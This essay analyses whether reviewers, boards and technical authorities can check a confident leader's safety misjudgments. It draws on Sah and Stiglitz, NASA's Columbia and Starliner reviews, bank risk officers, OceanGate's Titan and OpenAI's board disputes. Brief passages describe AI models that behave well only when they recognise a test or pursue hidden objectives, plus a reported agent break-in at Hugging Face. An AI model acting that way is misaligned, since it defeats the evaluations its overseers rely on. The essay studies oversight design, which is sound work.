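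Fitzgerald tested whether patents fell after a firm lost its founder because it had lost an inventor. The drop remained after controlling for the chief executive's own patents and for whether they had a doctorate or a technical degree. Founders therefore seem to contribute something besides technical skill, perhaps authority over researchers or a willingness to persist with an idea. Those qualities would help a founder push through an unusual safety method, or keep going with one that doesn't work.

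Broad experience may do more for physical safety than specialist knowledge. *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) found that injury and illness rates were about 13 percent lower at companies whose chief executives had management skills useful in many industries. These leaders gave staff lighter workloads, hired more sensibly and maintained better information. This gives some support to having a generalist run the company while a specialist runs the research. But recognizing a deceptive model may depend less on ordinary management than preventing workplace injuries does.

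No study looks separately at people who are both chief executive and head of research. Studies of founders include people who left research to others, and a patent doesn't show whether a chief executive still directs any research. To measure the effect of holding both roles, researchers would need to compare founders who run both research and strategy with equally technical founders at similar companies who have given one of them up, and count safety failures instead of patents or profits. There are very few AI labs to compare, and serious failures are rare enough that even a large difference in risk might take many years to show up.

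## Whether a check can see an error the leader has missed

The damage from a leader's mistakes about safety depends on how many of them someone else catches. Even an honest, skilled reviewer who is free to object may catch few of them if they rely on the same misleading evidence and assumptions as the leader.

### One approval or two

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies and polyarchies as ways of approving projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one screener approves it and then a second does too. In a polyarchy, two screeners work separately, and a project that one rejects can still go ahead if the other approves it.

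Suppose a lab's leader mistakenly approves 10 percent of unsafe plans, a reviewer approves 20 percent, and their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss a flaw that the leader has missed. If a plan needs both approvals, the reviewer approves a fifth of the unsafe plans that the leader approved, so 2 percent of all unsafe plans go ahead. If either person can approve a plan, 28 percent go ahead, because only the 72 percent that both reject are stopped.

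The second rule is much worse than having no reviewer. A lab can follow it without meaning to. A chief executive whose plan is rejected by one adviser may sincerely think the adviser is wrong, ask another, and go ahead if that one approves.

Requiring both approvals also stops more safe plans. If the leader rejects 10 percent of safe plans and the reviewer independently rejects 15 percent, 76.5 percent of safe plans get both approvals.

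| Rule | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides alone | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Both must approve | 2 percent | 23.5 percent |
| Either can approve | 28 percent | 1.5 percent |

Neither arrangement is always better. The choice depends on how many of the proposed plans are unsafe, how much harm an unsafe plan does and how much a safe one is worth. Suppose 5 percent of plans are unsafe. Compared with letting the leader decide alone, requiring the reviewer's approval stops another 8 percent of the unsafe plans and another 13.5 percent of the safe ones. The reviewer is worth having if

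0.05 × 0.08 × harm > 0.95 × 0.135 × benefit,

which means that an unsafe plan has to do at least 32 times as much harm as a safe plan does good. A model release that could cause a catastrophe easily passes that test, especially since the lab can usually fix a rejected plan and propose it again, so a wrong rejection costs only the delay. An ordinary research experiment usually doesn't, so the leader can keep more freedom there.

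A third person can reduce both kinds of error. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how many members must agree when each evaluation takes resources. If three people each misjudge 10 percent of unsafe plans and 10 percent of safe ones, and any two of them can approve a plan, the committee misjudges only 2.8 percent of each kind. But this again assumes that their errors are independent, and a lab may struggle to find three people who can judge a new model and don't think alike.

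### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

If the reviewer misses 80 percent of the flaws that the leader misses, requiring both approvals lets 8 percent of unsafe plans through instead of 2 percent. The lab still rejects nearly as many safe plans but gets only a quarter of the protection.

This reviewer could still catch 80 percent of all unsafe plans by doing well on the ones the leader would have rejected anyway, so a board that checked only the reviewer's overall accuracy would not notice the problem. It needs to know how the reviewer does on the plans the leader gets wrong. If a weaker reviewer missed half of all unsafe plans, but made errors independently of the leader, only 5 percent of unsafe plans would get past both.

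The reviewer has to be able to tell a safe plan from an unsafe one, and to do it in a different way from the leader. Independence alone isn't enough. The errors of a coin toss are independent of the leader's, and a coin toss would also cut the figure to 5 percent, but it would reject half of the safe plans the leader approves.

Suppose that of every 100 unsafe plans a leader approves, 50 look safe because of a defect in the tests, 30 because of an assumption that everyone in the leader's school of research shares, and 20 because the leader misread a result. A reviewer whom the leader trained and hired, and who reads the same report, will probably catch only the last 20, even with no wish to please the leader. More time, reading or courage won't help with the other 80, because the report contains no sign of them.

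Hiring adds a further difficulty. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when authority to appoint them is more centralized, because a very capable person at the top makes many good appointments and a poor one makes many bad ones. If the same is true of safety reviewers, a leader with good judgment will choose excellent reviewers but hardly need them, while a leader with poor judgment will choose reviewers who share that poor judgment.

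Using separate teams doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting one another, then ran a million tests. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were hard, and different people got them wrong. Similarly, a model that has learned to behave well whenever it recognizes a test could fool any number of teams that used recognizable tests.

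AI reviewers may have the same weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. This is a further reason for Anthropic not to rely on Claude's reviews of its risk assessments, since Claude is trained with the same methods as the models it helps to assess.

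Separate data is the best remedy for the 50 plans with defective tests. The reviewer needs to write and run tests that the leader's team hasn't seen, which takes computing power and staff. Even a small budget helps if the reviewer uses it to measure things the leader's team didn't. Repeating the team's tests more carefully would catch arithmetic errors but not a badly chosen question.

For the 30 plans that rest on a shared assumption, the reviewer should come from a different school of research. Someone who has spent years breaking safety training will doubt things that its developers take for granted. OpenAI has such a person in Kolter, but Anthropic's Kaplan comes from the same school as Amodei. A reviewer from a different school will also object to some safe plans, so the board should expect more false alarms and not treat each one as proof that the reviewer is bad at the job.

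*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how access to a model affects what reviewers can find. Researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The study covered only one model and four teams, and the teams had been told to look for something wrong, which reviewers ordinarily are not. Still, it is a good argument for embedded evaluators over outsiders who get a finished model.

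A lab could measure how often its reviewers miss the same flaws as its leader. The leader and a reviewer would separately judge a set of models, some with flaws planted by a third team, and write down their verdicts before talking. The board would learn how many of the leader's misses the reviewer caught. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but the exercise would at least identify a reviewer who caught none of the leader's misses.

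### NASA after Columbia

NASA has been trying for two decades to build a technical check that doesn't depend on the managers it checks. The effort began after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard.

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras, but shuttle managers did not pursue them, in part because nobody could show they were necessary. The engineers could not show that without knowing how bad the damage was, which they wanted the pictures to find out. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

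The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Some engineers did not raise their worries in the main meetings. The managers seem to have sincerely believed that the foam was harmless, so this was a safety misjudgment in the sense used here. The people who doubted that belief lacked the one piece of evidence that could have settled the matter.

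NASA had safety staff when it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, investigators had criticized a "silent safety" system that lacked resources, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a much more vigorous system, but it found safety staff who attended meetings and contributed little, and program managers and engineers whose attitudes were "clearly overconfident".

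The independent technical authority that the board recommended was meant to take the technical rules away from the people running the program. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one of its members, Stephen Turcotte, says in the journalist Graham Warwick's account of the findings. According to the text of the recommendation in Spaceflight Now, the authority would

- set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
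- analyze hazards across the whole system
- decide what counted as an anomaly
- verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters would directly fund the independent technical authority proposed after the Columbia accident, so the shuttle program could not cut the authority's budget. The authority would also decide what counts as an anomaly. That power matters because once the program had classed foam strikes as routine, a new strike no longer gave anyone a reason to stop.

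NASA eventually set up three technical authorities instead of one, for engineering, safety and health. Russ DeLoach, who ran the safety authority during the Starliner flight, told reporters that the three did not exist at the time of either shuttle accident (SpaceNews, 2024). NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center, which can run its own tests and analyses for any program. Program managers still decide whether to go ahead with a risk, but the technical authorities have to agree, and disagreements go to more senior officials. For a crewed flight, officials present and resolve formal dissents at an agency-wide readiness review (NASA, 2024).

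### The Starliner flight

The hardest recent test of these arrangements was the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of the capsule's 28 steering thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while it could not move toward the station. The crew and controllers got four of the thrusters working again and docked.

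The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), which describes the investigation NASA released in February 2026, says that thrusters had already failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than the temperatures at which engineers had tested them. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. The capsule also lacked a required level of backup for the engine burn that would bring it home. That flaw dated from early in the design, but according to SpaceQ (2026), nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

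All three technical authorities were in place during those years, so their formal independence was not enough. The investigators blamed, among other things, a hands-off contract under which NASA bought flights as a service and had limited insight into the capsule's development. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* adds that NASA was initially overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight. NASA had a limited contractual right to Boeing's flight simulator data but did not exercise it, so it never fully analyzed the failures in the simulations. In terms of the two-reviewer example, NASA relied on Boeing's evidence and shared the company's confidence.

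The decision after docking went better. In mid-August an informal poll of NASA officials found some ready to bring the astronauts home on Starliner, some opposed and some waiting for more data. Engineers testing a similar thruster on the ground found that Teflon parts in the valves could swell and block propellant. On August 24 NASA polled twelve of its organizations, including the three technical authorities, and all twelve recommended bringing the capsule home empty (SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Starliner Will Return Empty, Still Confident in Boeing* (2024)). Ken Bowersox, who chaired the review, said that until a week earlier he had thought they might get the answers they needed to put the crew aboard.

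A thruster in a different part of the spacecraft failed during the empty capsule's descent. According to the investigators, losing one more thruster would have killed anyone on board.

All twelve organizations that voted had spent weeks looking at much of the same data, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions would have been. The new tests probably mattered more than the number of voters. NASA could also bring the astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule, and Starliner had already met the test objectives that needed a crew, so NASA lost little by refusing to use it for the return. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, wrongly rejecting a safe plan would now do little harm, so it made sense to demand a lot of evidence before approving one. An AI lab can do something similar by keeping an older model in service, so that customers still have a model to use if the lab holds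 back a new one.

Later reviews disagree about how well NASA handled dissent during those weeks. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA's approach. The panel, a group of outside experts that Congress set up in 1968, wrote that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. A year later, the investigators reported that some interviewees had felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe. Interviewees described shouting in meetings, and one compared opposing the program's view to "pushing a rock uphill". People outside the program felt excluded from important decisions, and there were complaints that people shared data selectively.

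The manager of NASA's commercial crew program had given a milder account in September 2024. The Space Review quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting."

Both accounts may be partly right. The panel sat in on the formal readiness reviews and talked to senior managers, and in those settings the authorities could speak and did. The investigators interviewed 66 people, down to line engineers, about what happened before the formal meetings. A formal right to dissent can work well for those who use it even if the working meetings discourage others from getting that far. The panel noticed some problems, including confusion about whether NASA or Boeing was responsible for certain decisions, and a waiver for some thrusters that apparently lacked the right test data. But an overseer that hears mostly from an organization's senior people will mostly learn what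 they believe, even if it asks hard questions, as this panel did. Michael Roberto (2026), who co-wrote a study of the Columbia mission, sees many of the same difficulties in the two cases.

NASA also took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. The power to make that classification is close to one the Columbia board had wanted an independent body to hold. The equivalent in an AI lab is the power to decide whether a strange test result is an incident. If the leader holds that power and sincerely believes the result is harmless, the incident procedure may never start.

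In its next report, the panel said a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards across programs, enough resources and lasting support from the agency's leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026). The panel doubted that NASA could maintain these conditions, given its staff losses and uncertain budgets. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028 because the capsule needs further redesign (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, 2026).

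NASA's experience is a case history, so we can't test how the Starliner flight would have gone without technical authorities. It is moderately good evidence for separate testing and rather weaker evidence for separate titles.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks allow a statistical comparison because many have a chief risk officer, but the officer's standing varies widely between banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) combined details of the risk staff at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies into a single index. In the version they published in 2013, a bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board had an experienced and active risk committee.

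In a 2012 version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli report that banks with higher scores in 2006, before the financial crisis, had fewer bad loans, better operating results, better share returns and lower tail risk during the crisis. Tail risk is roughly how much a bank's shares lose on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks that scored higher in one year had lower tail risk and higher profits relative to their assets in the next.

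The risk officer may not have caused any of this. A cautious chief executive may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dubious mortgages. Causation might also run backward, since a bank that has taken on a lot of risk may strengthen its risk staff in response. That would hide some of the benefit of having them.

Ellul and Yerramilli did much to address this. They used each bank's earlier score to predict its later risk, and they compared banks with themselves over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between a cautious bank and a bold one. In the 2010 version, the result held after they allowed for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed the bank's performance, and used a method designed for cases in which risk and risk controls influence each other.

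These methods can't easily separate the risk officer's effect from a change of attitude at the top. If a bank gets a more careful chief executive who promotes the risk officer this year and sells the risky assets next year, the data will look just as they would if the officer had forced the sale. This matters a lot for AI labs, where the case of interest is a confident leader with a strong reviewer. Leaders who are confident that their plans are safe may seldom choose strong reviewers, so the sample may include few banks that had both.

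In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in the 2007–2008 crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The difference was mostly smaller losses. More common measures of good governance, such as board independence, had little connection with results or were even associated with worse ones.

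That fits the argument that the leader should not control what the board hears. But the study compares different banks in a single crisis, so reverse causation is a bigger problem for it than for Ellul and Yerramilli's. A board that wants to hear from its risk officer directly is probably more watchful in other ways too. Boards may also have changed the reporting line after an earlier scare that had already made the bank more careful.

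By contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that at 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010, appointing a chief risk officer was associated with greater use of new and risky kinds of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset. The paper offers two explanations. Many risk officers had learned to think of derivatives as a way to raise shareholder value, so they shared the traders' view. Traders may also have policed themselves less once someone else was in charge of risk.

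These findings need not conflict, because Pernell and colleagues studied whether a bank had a risk officer, while the other two studies were mainly about the officer's standing and access to the board. A bank can appoint an officer who has little power and shares the traders' beliefs. None of the three studies measured how often a risk officer spotted a danger that the chief executive had missed. The closest evidence is the finding about derivatives, which suggests that an expert who shares the leader's theory of what is safe can make an organization bolder.

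## Whether a check holds when the leader resists it

A reviewer who spots a leader's mistake still has to get the work stopped, and a leader who sincerely thinks the plan is safe will probably resist. At the submersible company OceanGate and at OpenAI, senior people objected to what a founder was doing, and most of the objectors left while the founder stayed. These cases are well known because the checks failed, so we can't infer from them how often leaders quietly back down. But witnesses in both cases have testified under oath, and their testimony describes in unusual detail what the objectors could do and how the leader responded.

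### OceanGate's objectors

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate to make the deep ocean easier to reach, and later sold places on dives to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On June 18, 2023, the carbon-fiber hull of his submersible, *Titan*, imploded, killing Rush and the four people with him. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush was OceanGate's chief executive, chief pilot, main investor and board secretary, and several employees also considered him the safety officer.

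OceanGate's chief executive had not always had so much control. From 2016 David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was the director of marine operations, responsible for the safety of crew and passengers. In January 2018 Lochridge reported on his inspection of the first *Titan* hull and its systems, listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He thought nobody should use the submersible in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them, but he had no power to enforce this.

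Rush and other managers met Lochridge the next day, and Rush recorded the two-hour conversation. Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. Rush agreed that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful attitude to safety, but said that Lochridge's idea of the right way to do things was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Four days later OceanGate fired Lochridge. The recording is better evidence than most later testimony by former employees, because Rush is dead and cannot answer them. It suggests that Rush understood the objection and thought it was wrong.

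In February, Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him in June, accusing him of sharing confidential information with the agency. An OSHA investigator had emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never arrived, and OSHA never began its own investigation because of a backlog. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to be over. He later testified that it was "inevitable something was going to happen" (Michigan Public, 2025). The Coast Guard now calls the case a missed opportunity for the government to step in early.

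Other people objected too, with varying amounts of authority.

| Year | Who objected | What they could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist | Warn Rush that his planned passenger dives would be illegal | Rush said he would operate in international waters and, if necessary, "buy a congressman" |
| 2018 | More than 20 submersible professionals | Sign a letter urging him to follow industry practice | Rush phoned one of them to complain |
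| 2019 | The owner of another submersible, who heard cracking on a test dive | Advise Rush that the hull probably had a defect | Rush planned up to five more dives |
| 2021 | The mission director on a *Titanic* dive | Order *Titan* to drop its weight tray and surface | Rush overruled the order, because there was no spare tray |
| 2022 | A contractor | Complain to a manager | The manager said she lacked an "explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home early |

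The mission director had the most formal power of these five, since OceanGate's safety manual allowed them to cancel a dive. But the mission director reported to Rush, who was often the pilot receiving the order. Rush proposed waiting on the ocean floor for up to 24 hours until a backup release corroded through, but the crew eventually freed the weights without losing the tray.

### The refusal that worked

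Tony Nissen, OceanGate's engineering director, stopped an expedition. In the spring of 2019 Rush asked him to approve that summer's dives to the *Titanic*. Nissen testified that he refused because the hull was flexing too much and the monitoring data pointed to serious structural problems. Rush scheduled more test dives instead. In late May a pilot shining a flashlight behind the hull's lining found a crack that turned out to be about four feet long. OceanGate canceled the expedition and later scrapped the hull.

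Nissen succeeded because Rush wanted his approval and could not easily fake it. The approval was also for a particular expedition, so Nissen could block that expedition just by declining, whereas Lochridge had to persuade someone to act on a report.

In July OceanGate fired Nissen. By his account, Rush told him that two directors thought he should have known the hull was compromised, and that either he or Rush had to go, adding, "It's not going to be me." The company told customers it had lost its support ship and did not mention the crack.

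Lochridge had complained that both Rush and the engineering director dismissed his warnings. If the heads of operations and engineering had objected together in January 2018, Rush would have had to overrule or replace them both at once. By the time Nissen refused, Lochridge had been gone for more than a year.

### OceanGate's board and outside certification

OceanGate's bylaws gave its board authority over the company, and the board met regularly, but Rush, the chief executive, controlled most of the information it received. A retired Coast Guard rear admiral who served on the board told investigators that Rush used the meetings to explain what he was going to do. The admiral, who still considered Rush a hero, could not recall any director ever disagreeing. He also said he had no regulatory expertise and had told Rush so several times, though a press release had advertised him as having it.

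At least one board member probably had useful technical knowledge. A former engineering director said that this board member, an electrical engineer by training, was responsible for the hardware in *Titan*'s hull-monitoring system. The board member might have understood a warning about the data, but he would have been judging a system he had helped to make, and Rush largely controlled whether such a warning reached the board.

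Outside certification could have provided a check that Rush did not control. Classification societies check a vessel's design, construction and testing against published standards. One of them, the American Bureau of Shipping, had classed OceanGate's earlier submersible, *Antipodes*. But Rush claimed that such societies held back innovation, and OceanGate never registered *Titan* in any country or had either of its hulls classed. In 2019 the company asked about registering it in the Bahamas, but did not reply after learning that the authorities there would require classification. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists", in part to avoid American rules on passenger vessels.

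The Coast Guard blamed its own rules as well. Its main guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, and the international standards were voluntary. Certification caught no problems at OceanGate because Rush could choose to skip it. Similarly, AI labs can still decline embedded evaluators.

### The bang after Dive 80

OceanGate relied on a monitoring system to warn of trouble in the hull. Acoustic sensors counted the cracking sounds that carbon fiber makes under stress, and strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed. Rush set the criteria for counting a sound. The display turned yellow at 30 to 50 counts and red above 50. Engineers wanted an audible alarm too, but a former engineering director testified that Rush was totally against it.

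Employees said that a yellow warning required the pilot to end the dive, but investigators found no such written rule and no dive that anyone had ended because of a warning. Rush often told people that the system would predict an imminent failure during a dive. An engineer at the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory testified that it couldn't, though its data could help decide before a dive whether the hull was still fit.

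On July 15, 2022, a loud bang came from *Titan* as it returned from Dive 80 (the company's count included dives by the scrapped hull). The engineering director, one of Nissen's successors, noticed that a few strain readings had shifted and told Rush. Rush concluded that the submersible had probably moved in its frame and that no further investigation was necessary.

Plotting the hull's strain against depth made the damage easy to see, but OceanGate plotted strain against time, which hid it. A sound hull deforms roughly in proportion to the pressure on it, so a plot of strain against depth should be nearly straight, as it was for earlier dives. From Dive 81 onward, the line bent at shallow depths, which strongly suggested that layers of carbon fiber had separated. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that *Titan*, which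 imploded on Dive 88, should have gone out of service immediately after Dive 80.

The two agencies differ somewhat on what OceanGate knew. The NTSB found that the company was unaware of the damage because its analysis was flawed. The U.S. Coast Guard left open whether people had failed to review the readings, misunderstood them or willfully ignored them. The Coast Guard also found that nobody at the company with the authority to judge *Titan*'s safety could interpret the strain data. The company needed somebody who could read the data as well as somebody who could stop the dives, because even an engineering director with a firm veto might not have used it in 2022.

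That engineering director left in early 2023, saying that safety "was being compromised way too much". Rush didn't fill the job, so there was no longer anyone whose approval he needed. The Coast Guard believes he kept it vacant so that nobody could block the 2023 expedition as Nissen had blocked the one in 2019. It may be right, but OceanGate was also asking employees to go without pay at the time, which would have made it hard to hire a replacement.

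Rush presumably thought *Titan*'s hull would hold, since he was piloting the submersible when it failed. That makes his decision to dive a misjudgment about safety. But he had also overstated how thoroughly OceanGate had tested *Titan*, and the company had driven out people who might have corrected him. His misconduct seems to have come largely from his confidence. If he was certain that the hull was sound, he would have thought that misleading a customer or firing a critic put nobody in danger.

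### OpenAI's joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. According to a summary of their investigation by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then one of OpenAI's directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting.

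Accounts differ on whether Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear about the test at the time. Windows Central reports that Altman was at the board meeting and didn't share the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. If Altman didn't know, then one of the two companies that had created the safety board ignored it. If he did, he withheld a breach of a safety rule from the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Either way, the directors took the breach seriously, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led them to dismiss him.

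Other disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about safety approvals. In a 2025 biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that he told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman told Mira Murati, the technology chief, that the legal department thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review. OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati that he hadn't said that.

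None of these reports shows that an unsafe model was released or that anyone was hurt. An honest chief executive could also misremember which of three features had been approved. But the safety board could protect OpenAI only if people sent it every model and told the directors truthfully what it had decided. Toner found the discrepancy because she asked for documents, which a director who trusted Altman would have had little reason to do.

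### Sutskever's memo

The next objector, Sutskever, had much more power as OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and one of its six directors. At Musk's trial against OpenAI in May 2026, he testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board did it, and had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he collected his evidence in a 52-page document. In it, he alleged a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman set executives against one another. He also called this conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

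Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had waited because he wanted a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he expected Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them.

Keeping the memo secret protected the effort but weakened the evidence. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* confirms that the memo included screenshots, some of which Sutskever said came from Murati. He admitted that he had believed her without checking some of her claims with the people involved. He couldn't have asked many of them without Altman finding out. The directors therefore had to judge Altman on evidence he had had no chance to answer, much of it secondhand.

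### Altman's removal and return

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. They had the legal power to do this, and Altman had no special votes to stop them. He responded by negotiating for his return, backed by investors and most of the staff.

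More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Staff and Microsoft pressed the directors to rehire Altman (GZERO Media, *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*). Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned as chief executive after four days, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Of the directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

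A new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not a full report. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority and had sincerely believed their explanation, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

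Testimony at the 2026 trial is consistent with that, though it makes trust and safety look less distinct. Toner said that no single cause had led to the dismissal and that the board was responding to a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley testified that she worried Altman wasn't forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. She also said that Altman had misled another director into thinking she wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently co-written a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

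A board that can't rely on what the chief executive says will struggle to supervise safety, even if it has no complaint about any particular model. But the directors never told staff that Altman was wrong about a specific danger. Some researchers might have supported them if they could have pointed to a test result. Instead, they accused him of dishonesty in general terms and gave no public examples, so employees had little reason to risk their jobs or shares. The case is therefore good evidence about whether a board can dismiss a popular founder, but weaker evidence about whether it could stop one model.

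### The October 2026 dismissals

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had far less power than a director. They could raise concerns but could not block a release.

OpenAI first explained the firings on about October 1, saying an internal investigation had found that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of it might have gone to an outside AI safety group. On October 8 the researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling information and wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's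 *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts in more detail. Korbak said OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' behavior monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or the policies.

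Both sides may be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher could believe a document was safe to share with METR, while a manager sincerely saw sharing it as a serious breach that exposed trade secrets. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and it can't let each employee decide which ones to give away. It had also promised to let outside safety monitors into the company, and in November it named METR as one of them. But it made that promise before the researchers wrote their letter, so keeping it is only weak evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to limit what METR learned. OpenAI also hasn't published its evidence for removing three people whose work could expose its mistakes. Nothing public shows whether Altman was involved.

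Even if OpenAI was right about the three, their former colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so cautious employees will tell evaluators less than the rules permit. California's SB 53 may not help, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting an independent lawyer examine the investigation and publish what staff may tell an evaluator. The Safety and Security Committee would be the natural body to order this, since the letter was addressed to it and most of the company's managers have a stake in the answer.

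OceanGate's lawsuit against Lochridge also accused him of sharing confidential information. The resemblance to the OpenAI case is limited, because Lochridge had complained to a government agency under a law that protects such complaints, and the investigation at OpenAI may have found a real violation. But both cases show how easily a dispute about safety can become one about secrecy. A leader who thinks the work is safe will see little benefit in an outsider learning about it, and will naturally focus on the harm it could do.

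### Why the objectors lost

Rush controlled information so thoroughly that OceanGate's directors apparently never opposed him. OpenAI's directors did oppose their chief executive, but they had to gather evidence in secret from a few senior people and then couldn't share enough of it to convince anyone else. Regular private meetings between directors and technical staff would have helped at both companies. If the meetings are routine, an engineer can attend one without accusing anybody, and a director can check a story with several people without alerting the chief executive.

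OceanGate could fire Lochridge and Nissen and carry on, because the submersible could still dive without them. By contrast, when OpenAI's directors fired Altman, most of the company threatened to follow him. Nissen's case suggests a rule to protect a technical veto, which is that if the person whose approval is required leaves, the work should stop until the board has appointed a replacement. A leader would then gain nothing by leaving the post empty, although they could still try to fill it with someone likely to agree with them.

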